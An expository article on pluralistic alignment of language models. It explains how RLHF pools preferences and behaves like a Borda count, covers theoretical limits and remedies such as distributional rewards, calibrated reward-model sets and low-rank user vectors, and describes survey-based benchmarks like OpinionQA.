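# Adapting language models to individual and group values from a few examples

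## What adapting a model to someone's values involves

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After first training the model on a great deal of text, developers adjust it using human judgments about which of its answers are better. They usually collect these judgments from many people and fit the model to a single standard for all users. Researchers who study adaptation to individual and group values try instead to fit the model to a particular person or community, using only a few answers, a few choices between responses, or a short series of questions. They call this few-shot adaptation when the model has only a handful of examples, often fewer than twenty.

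A shared standard causes trouble on questions where people disagree and none of them is mistaken. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and list three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Suppose a cyclist wants broad expansion, a wheelchair user wants exemptions for people who depend on a car, and a shopkeeper who relies on van deliveries wants no change. All three ask an assistant to help them write to the council. An assistant tuned to the average of their views would argue for expansion with exemptions. That suits the wheelchair user, but the cyclist gets a weaker version of his case and the shopkeeper gets a letter supporting a policy she opposes. If the assistant only lists considerations on each side to avoid taking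 a position, none of them gets the letter they wanted.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The shared standard comes mostly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now part of a longer sequence of training stages, but it is still the part that deals with human preferences.

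The raw material is the preference comparison, a record that someone preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable by minimizing $-\log P$ over all the comparisons. Each comparison raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and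 the change is largest when the current rewards rank the pair wrongly. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

The formula doesn't identify who made each choice. If annotators choose a response two times out of three, they may all be wavering, or two-thirds may be firmly for it and one-third firmly against. The fitted reward is the same in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that the approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. The annotators also don't necessarily decide what counts as a good answer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often chooses which values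 to prioritize.

Suppose the cyclist and the shopkeeper each rank the compromise, expansion with exemptions, second, and the wheelchair user prefers current access to broad expansion without exemptions. If we pool the three residents' votes, expansion with exemptions beats each alternative by two votes to one, and current access beats broad expansion by the same margin. The Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit these votes are about 0.47 for expansion with exemptions, 0 for current access and −0.47 for broad expansion (only the differences between rewards matter).

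The reward model then shapes the language model through an objective with two parts. In the standard form that Halpern and colleagues give, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the answers of the two have drifted apart. The number $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward reward. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

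Suppose the starting model argued for each position a third of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model argues for exemptions about 50 percent of the time, for current access 31 percent and for broad expansion 19 percent. At $\beta = 5$ the figures are roughly 90, 9 and 1 percent, even though the residents were split evenly among the three positions. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can have this effect, magnifying aggregation errors that looked minor when the reward model was fitted. They also review a proof that this kind of fitting ranks responses the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that favors broad acceptability over strong support.

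Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same problem with fewer components. It does not help the cyclist or the shopkeeper, because the comparisons still don't identify who made them.

### Learning what someone wants, and acting on it

To serve the three residents separately, the system has to find out what each of them wants and change its output accordingly. Choosing and asking questions to learn someone's preferences is called preference elicitation, and changing the output is called adaptation. A system can be good at one and poor at the other, and an overall score does not show which one failed.

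Elicitation fails when the questions don't allow for the person's view. If the assistant offers the wheelchair user only broad expansion or current access, she picks current access, and from the record she then seems to agree with the shopkeeper. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that respondents can't select a viewpoint that isn't among the candidates, so a dataset may draw on a very diverse group of people and still record only a narrow range of opinions.

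*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney, gives a clear example of failed adaptation. The researchers put 20 of a person's own decisions into the prompt as in-context examples, which guide a model's output without changing its weights, the internal numbers set by training. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement in how well the language models predicted that person's decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82 percent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 percent in another, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models did not use. The study covers one moral domain and models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't settle what prompting can do in general, but it does show that a shortage of data can't explain every failure of personalization.

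A system can apply what it learns about a person at several points, and most methods differ mainly in which one they use.

The simplest way to adapt a model is through the prompt, which can include a demographic label, a set of in-context examples, or a value profile, which is a written description of the person's values. The weights don't change, so the same model can serve people with different values. But the output may change without getting closer to the person's views. For example, a model told that a user has a wheelchair may produce stock opinions about wheelchair users. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for evidence that the added information moves the output toward independently collected human answers, not just away from the default.

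The information can also go into the reward model, so that a response's score depends on who is asking. The reward model often represents that person with a user vector, a short list of numbers inferred from their choices. The cyclist and the shopkeeper then get different rankings of the same three letters. The developer can use those rankings to pick among several drafts or to train the language model further.

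Finally, training can write the information into the model's weights, using data from one person or group. Some methods use meta-learning, which trains the model on many people or groups so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. Changes to the weights last beyond a single prompt, but they carry over any flaws in the data, and more training cannot make up for options that people were never offered.

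Wu and Bodhwani use slightly different categories. They count reward models and weights together as learned parameters, and they add the step of combining the outputs of several models that each represent a different perspective. The weighting matters in that step because, if the designer gives every model equal weight, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

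### Values, tastes and style

Much of what people want from an assistant has nothing to do with values. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply is blunt advice to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another opens with sympathy and then gives much the same advice. Someone who prefers the second reply has shown which tone they like, but not what they think is right or whose interests they think should come first.

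This section uses "values" to mean a person's judgments of right and wrong and of social priority. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines human values as socially and culturally shaped principles that guide judgments, preferences and behavior, but that definition can be read very broadly, so the narrower one is more useful here. Questions of values include who should get a kidney and whether deliveries matter more than quiet streets, while reply length, warmth and the use of bullet points are matters of taste. Some cases fall in between. How firmly an assistant should word its answer on assisted dying is partly a matter of manner, but a person may also believe that hedging on such a question is wrong.

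The distinction matters because a preference comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. If the cyclist picks the letter for broad expansion, and that letter is also shorter, a method may learn that he likes short letters. It will still predict his later choices well as long as the letters for broad expansion are also the shorter ones. This confusion is likely with ordinary preference data because, according to Lambert, training on preferences is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A method that predicts such choices accurately may have learned only how a person likes to be spoken to. Evidence about values has to come from stricter comparisons, such as pairs of responses that match in style but differ in position, or from questions like the kidney allocations, where style hardly matters.

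### Three meanings of pluralism

Even in studies that are clearly about values, "representing people who disagree" can mean different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of these meanings, and much later work uses its terms.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views on a question in one response. It is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or significant parts of the population would agree with it. On the car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic response presents broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and current access. Someone has to decide which views to include, and including too wide a range creates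 false balance. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage (how many of the views that people hold appear in the response) with validity (how many of the views in the response are ones that people hold).

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to faithfully take on a specified perspective. In the streets example, the model is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, and its response is judged on whether it explains and follows that priority coherently. This form is the closest to what the three residents wanted when they asked for their letters. Somebody must still decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues note that broadly defined attributes can lead to stereotyping.

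Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a population does. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, 50 percent of residents favor broad expansion, 30 percent favor expansion with exemptions and 20 percent favor current access, so the model should give those answers at those rates. Researchers want this from a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it would be odd in an adviser, since the shopkeeper would get her own view back one time in five. Early evidence suggested that alignment training pushes models away from this goal. In nearly every pair of models that Sorensen and colleagues tested, the aligned version matched human survey answers less closely than the pre-alignment version. Those models, which include LLaMA 2 and GPT-3, are now several generations old.

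A system does not have to satisfy all of these definitions, and they can conflict. For example, a model that always presents every reasonable view cannot also choose single views at the same rates people do.

Wu and Bodhwani ask both what a model should do with disagreement and whose judgments count as the reference: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference. Some of the 29 fall under more than one form, so there are 38 entries in total: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. These counts come from one coding pass without an independent second coder, so they are only a rough map of the literature. Still, a striking number of papers discuss pluralism without naming the people they mean to represent.

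### One user and a whole population

Personalization does not fit neatly into this scheme. Sorensen and colleagues list it as an important application of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate subject, because accurately predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. Their position is stronger on what counts as evidence.

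One reason is that a system can seem to personalize well while leaving out one position entirely. In the hypothetical city with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a system that predicts correctly for everyone who favors some form of expansion, and wrongly for everyone who wants to keep current access, is right for 80 percent of users. The score could be even higher if the test users were volunteers from a cycling club.

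Matching a population overall also doesn't mean that a model matches its members. Wu and Bodhwani construct a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In the first group 80 percent of people choose option A, and in the second 20 percent do, but the model chooses A 20 percent of the time for the first group and 80 percent for the second. Overall, the model matches the population exactly because both choose A half the time, yet it is off by 60 percentage points in each group. The example shows that claims about how well a model matches a population, the groups within it and individuals each need separate evidence.

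Even if a system predicted every resident's position correctly, each of the three would get a persuasive letter for the position they already held, and none would learn what the others think unless the system also laid out the opposing views. The council would still have to adopt a single street plan. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs; a designer might reasonably choose to follow the majority, give neglected arguments more room, or protect whoever stands to lose most.

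## What theory says about pooled and scarce preference data

Pooling everyone's comparisons discards information about who preferred what and how strongly. Asking each person separately avoids this but leaves very little data per person. Theorists have studied both problems, mostly in simplified settings with one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Their proofs can show that a method must fail in some cases, but not how common those cases are.

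### Why a pooled reward model works like a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

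In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose 51 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 49 people rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

B wins, although the same majority prefers A to both B and C. A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists failure to choose a Condorcet winner among the known defects that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

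This happens because, when the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best, each response's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its observed win rates. In the example, A wins 51 percent of the time against B and 51 percent against C, for a total of 1.02. The totals for B and C are 1.49 and 0.49. These totals are the Borda scores divided by 100. A response needs a higher reward to reach a higher total, so the rewards follow the Borda order.

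The fitted rewards are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. They imply that B beats A 67 percent of the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. No single set of rewards can match all three win rates here, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's reward, which also raises its predicted win rate against A.

Without any comparisons involving C, A would have won by 51 votes to 49, so a response that nobody puts first can decide which of the other two wins. The 51 supporters of A can also make A win by all falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which changes the totals to 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive for annotators to misreport their preferences.

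The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward function that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data. The theorem is best read as describing the optimum of the training objective, which a particular reward model may not reach.

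Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel. If A's supporters like B almost as much, B is the obvious choice. If they find B worthless and the other 49 hardly care, A is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for a response (how much they value it) with its percentile among all the responses, and averaging the percentiles. A person's top response therefore counts the same whether it would change their life or they only slightly prefer it to the rest.

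They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

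Learning from pooled preferences still ranks responses by their average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition fails when people agree about some responses and disagree about others, as they do over the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that people always choose the response they prefer, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it.

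### Predicting a distribution of rewards

The same researchers propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the chance that people choose $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

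where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward levels. Both versions train by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The spread represents disagreement in the data, not a shortage of data, so it doesn't vanish as comparisons accumulate.

A model with fixed reward levels can fit the 100 people exactly. It assigns B a reward of 3, C a reward of 2, and A a reward of 4 with probability 0.51 or 1 with probability 0.49. A then beats each of the other two responses 51 percent of the time, and B always beats C. The developer can also see that people are split over A.

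Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. They hid the criterion from the model and measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the responses account for. In the version with means and standard deviations, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value shows that the model detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for which one applied.

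They then used the spread to avoid risky responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time. Scoring responses by the bottom 1 percent of the predicted distribution, using the version with fixed levels, reduced this to 13.4 percent. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

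This is good evidence that the method detects conflict, but the conflict came from two labeling instructions, which split the data much more cleanly than differences in people's values do. Avoiding contested responses also does little for a minority. In the example of the 100 people, scoring by the bottom of the distribution would choose B, since A's rewards include a 1. This scoring would probably also leave out the Pell Grant, which most users mildly dislike reading about. The predicted distribution doesn't record who is on which side, so a model can't use it alone to write different letters for the cyclist and the shopkeeper.

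### How much average utility pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a quantity called distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any model could have achieved divided by the average utility of the model a training method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. Each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

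They assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta (u(x) - u(y))$ in place of the difference in rewards. The function $u$ is the person's utility, and $\beta$ sets how reliably their choices follow it (this is not the $\beta$ in the RLHF objective). At $\beta \approx 4.6$, a person picks the best possible response over the worst 99 percent of the time.

This noise helps because people choose less consistently when their preference is weaker. Suppose A's 51 supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 49 people value B at 1 and A at 0. With noise, the supporters choose A over B only 61 percent of the time, while the others choose B 99 percent of the time. A then wins about 32 percent of its comparisons with B, rather than the 51 percent it would win without noise, so the data correctly favor B.

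But the noise is an imperfect measure of how strongly people feel. The logistic curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong shifts the choice probability by less than ten times as much. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population on which every method fails. For example, suppose one person in 100 values a particular response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99 value that response at 0 and everything else at 0.0043. At $\beta \approx 4.6$, the population's choices split 50–50 on every pair of responses. The data therefore can't distinguish the special response from the rest, even though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

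When each person contributes one comparison, no method can therefore guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many possible responses. This comes to about 2.34 at $\beta \approx 4.6$. If people answer several questions each, a more elaborate method might escape the limit by looking at which answers came from the same person. RLHF can't, because it ignores that information, which is a theoretical reason to record who made each choice.

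Nash learning from human feedback is one existing method that matches the limit. It uses no rewards and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It is named after the Nash equilibrium because it treats choosing a mix as a game against an opponent who picks a rival mix. If the 100 people always followed their original rankings, the method would give A every time.

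| Method | Distortion when the model may give any response | Distortion when the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most about 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and has no limit under some ways of pairing responses |

The figures in the table are Gölz and colleagues' bounds at $\beta \approx 4.6$. The bad result for RLHF in the last column requires an unusual setup, in which nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards are accurate for that response but wrong for the ones the model can produce, so training settles on an answer that only a tiny minority values. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when people compare responses drawn from the starting model. The bound on Nash learning is more solid because it holds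 however developers choose the pairs. But it concerns the worst case, and doesn't mean that Nash learning beats RLHF for every population.

The guarantee also covers only average utility across all users, which can be high even when one group does badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They point out that when two groups of equal size have opposite preferences, each valuing one response at 1 and the other at 0, any single policy has an average utility of one half, while a system that knows each user's group can reach 1.

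The algorithm keeps a separate mix of responses for each group on a list fixed in advance. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixes, and each new comparison from that user updates all of them. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. The amount of data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but small groups need a larger total sample. Group labels improve on this worst-case bound only if they are related to preferences. When members of a group share a favorite response and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

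Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for an untrained policy that serves the coffees at random. Both methods that trained one policy for everybody raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random serving did. The researchers call the study exploratory because they chose the groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample. The study shows that population-wide training can hurt groups, but it covers only coffee preferences, so it doesn't show that the same happens on questions of value.

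### Reproducing disagreement with several reward models

These limits apply to methods that produce a single policy, or one per known group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the two shares.

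Two reward models are enough for the 100 people. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.51, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.49. In general, Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward models are enough to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, however large the population. The reasoning is similar to that of an opinion poll. If we could draw $k$ annotators at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 annotators would give a typical error of about ten percentage points.

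Although a small set exists, Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every vote share known, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. In practice, they build the set step by step, training each new reward model on the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested sets of up to eight small reward models on four datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human votes. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that always sides with one response could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

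The method needs several people to judge the same pair so that it has a vote share to match. The datasets in the experiments averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per pair. Many alignment datasets keep only the majority's choice, which discards the vote shares needed for calibration. The method doesn't require information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

That convenience has a drawback, because different populations can produce identical vote shares. If half the people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues say that pairwise comparisons can't recover such first choices, and that their reward models need not correspond to any real group.

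Calibration error can also stay low when a system stops representing a minority. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models whose rankings differ unusually often from the population's preferences, with little increase in calibration error. They intend this as a safeguard against extreme views. But suppose 10 percent of people reverse the other 90 percent's preference on every pair. The minority's reward model would differ from a randomly chosen person's preference 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the majority's model, so a strict enough filter would remove the minority's model. The squared error after removal would be 0.01, even though the system would no longer represent the minority.

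Even a well-calibrated set of reward models doesn't determine which one to use for a particular person. The system could show a range of answers or sample one, but if the cyclist wants a letter in his own voice, it has to find out which view is his.

### How much a few answers can reveal

Answers to $N$ two-way choices can form at most $2^N$ patterns, so they can separate at most $2^N$ kinds of user. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) use this count in *FSPO*, a method for few-shot adaptation, when they describe a user's choices as an $N$-bit representation. Eight choices could separate up to 256 kinds of user if everyone answered without error.

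People do make errors. They misread a response, or pick the shorter one because they are tired. If 20 percent of choices go to the response the person actually likes less, and these errors are random, information theory gives the most that one choice can carry:

$$1 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 0.8 \log_2 0.8 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Eight choices then carry at most 2.2 bits, which is enough to distinguish four or five kinds of user ($2^{2.2} \approx 4.6$) rather than 256.

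Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the questions split the population evenly and that no question repeats what an earlier one revealed. The system learns much less from a comparison between two responses that the person finds nearly equal. If the person would choose one response 62 percent of the time, the choice carries about 0.04 bits of information, so asking informative questions can matter as much as asking more questions.

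Learning a person's preferences from scratch takes far more answers. Ten responses to a single prompt can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and identifying one ranking takes almost 22 bits, or nearly 80 answers with a 20 percent error rate. Few-shot adaptation therefore can't learn someone's preferences from their answers alone. It has to use those answers to choose among preference patterns the model has already learned from other people.

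### Why adaptation depends on what people share

A common way to supply those possibilities is to assume that people judge responses by the same few considerations and differ in how much weight they give each one. *LoRe* (2025) learns the considerations, called reward directions, from many users' comparisons. For a new user it keeps the directions fixed and learns only the weights, which serve as that person's user vector. In the notation of *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), which builds on *LoRe*, the probability that user $u$ prefers one response to another is

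$$P = \sigma(\Delta^\top V w_u)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta$ describes the difference between the two responses, $V$ holds the shared directions and $w_u$ the user's weights.

The three letters about car-free streets show how this reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the model has learned two directions, quiet streets and vehicle access, and scores each letter on both. The respective weights are 1 and 0.1 for the cyclist, 0.5 and 1 for the wheelchair user, and 0.1 and 1 for the shopkeeper.

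| Letter | Quiet streets | Vehicle access | Cyclist's reward | Wheelchair user's reward | Shopkeeper's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Expansion with exemptions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| Current access | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose a new resident picks broad expansion over current access. If her answer is sincere and neither weight is negative, she must care more about quiet streets than about vehicle access. She must then also prefer expansion with exemptions to current access, though she was never asked to compare them. One answer is enough to infer this because the other residents' data had already reduced the ways people might differ to two weights.

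*One for All* (2022) estimates how much pooling reduces the number of comparisons needed in a related model, where each person has an ideal response and everyone measures distance from their ideal in the same way. If $d$ numbers describe a response and there are $K$ users, each user needs on the order of $d + d^2/K$ comparisons. With $d = 100$, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10,100 comparisons for one person alone and 110 for each of a thousand people. With many users, learning the shared distance measure adds few comparisons per person, but learning each person's ideal still takes about $d$. Eight answers can be enough only if people differ in a handful of ways. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) likewise suggests that users with similar preferences could benefit more from a shared model.

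The people in the training data can't be too similar, though. If everyone gave quiet streets and vehicle access the same weight, no amount of their data would separate the two directions. User diversity is the central condition in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical study of models with shared directions and personal weights. Singh and colleagues reach a similar view from experience with meta-learning, in which they train a model to predict a user's choices from a few of that user's other choices. They found it crucial for the training data to be both highly diverse and coherent.

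Collecting more answers from a person cannot recover a value that the shared directions leave out. Suppose a resident opposes expansion because the city would enforce it with cameras, and nobody in the training data cared about surveillance. Two plans that differ only in their cameras get the same score on both directions, so the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being her choice, whatever weights it assigns her. When she picks current access over expansion, the model attributes her choice to a concern for vehicle access. Her few answers fit that explanation, and the assistant may write her a letter about deliveries rather than surveillance.

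People whose views are rare in the training data face a milder form of the problem. Suppose 99 percent of users are of one kind and 1 percent of another, the two kinds give opposite answers to four of the eight questions, and each answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Each answer typical of the rare kind multiplies the odds that a user belongs to it by four, and each answer typical of the common kind divides them by four. The odds start at 1 to 99, and three answers typical of the rare kind and one typical of the common kind raise them only to 16 to 99. The rare kind becomes the best guess only if all four answers are typical of it, which happens for 41 percent of rare users. A system that always makes the best guess would therefore classify more than 99 percent of all users correctly but misclassify 59 percent of the rare ones.

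## Predicting how groups answer opinion surveys

A few answers can only help a model choose among patterns it has already learned from other people. To learn those patterns, the model needs data in which many people answer the same questions, such as opinion surveys. Pollsters word the questions carefully, put them to thousands of people, and record traits such as age, party and country. Surveys also avoid much of the confusion between values and style, because "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" express opposite views in almost the same words.

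The usual task is to predict what share of a group picks each answer. Researchers name the group, or show the model some of the group's earlier answers, and then compare the model's answers with the group's. This tests both steerable and distributional pluralism, since the model must answer from a particular group's perspective and reproduce the disagreement within that group.

### Reading an opinion distribution from a model

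Most of this work uses two datasets from 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced one of them, OpinionQA. It is built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on topics from abortion to automation, that the Pew Research Center had asked people across the United States. For each question, the dataset gives the distribution of answers in the whole sample and in 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

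*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer.

To get a comparable distribution from a language model, researchers put the question and its lettered options in the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers keep only the probabilities of the letters and rescale them to sum to one. If a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, its opinion distribution is 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. Santurkar and colleagues leave out the "refused" option and analyze refusals separately. They use "the model's opinions"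 as shorthand and don't think of models as having opinions of their own.

To steer a model toward a group, researchers add a line to the prompt that gives the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, states it in a short biography, or tells the model to pretend to be a member of the group.

### How to measure agreement

Three measures of the gap between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are common in this research. Each equals 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

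Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$. It is the share of answers that would have to change to make the distributions equal.

Wasserstein distance also counts how far those answers would have to move. For options numbered 1 to $N$ in order, it is

$$\mathrm{WD}(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a scale that continues with "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the near miss and 3 for the opposite answer. Santurkar and colleagues chose it for this reason. They turn it into an alignment score by averaging $1 - \mathrm{WD}/(N-1)$ over the questions, so that 1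 is a perfect match.

Many questions in GlobalOpinionQA have no natural order of answers, so Durmus and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares each distribution with $M$, the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

The RLHF objective also uses KL to measure drift. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1, and the similarity score is 1 minus the distance.

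None of these measures helps if researchers apply it at the wrong level. The hypothetical model from Wu and Bodhwani that swaps the opinions of two equal groups still matches the population, because a population's distribution is the weighted average of its groups' distributions:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Both weights are one half in that case, so the errors in the two groups cancel. The table compares that model with two others.

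| Model's shares for A in the two groups | Total variation, whole population | Total variation, each group | Jensen-Shannon distance, each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 20% and 80% (reversed) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

The population figure is the same for all three models. The model that splits every group evenly uses no information about either group, yet it predicts their answers better than the model that reverses them. An even spread over the options is therefore a useful baseline for any score in this field.

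The weighted average only works if each person belongs to exactly one group. The groups in OpinionQA overlap, since the same respondent can count as a woman, a Southerner and a Democrat.

### What the first audits found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups matched the US population better than any model did. Most models differed from the population about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

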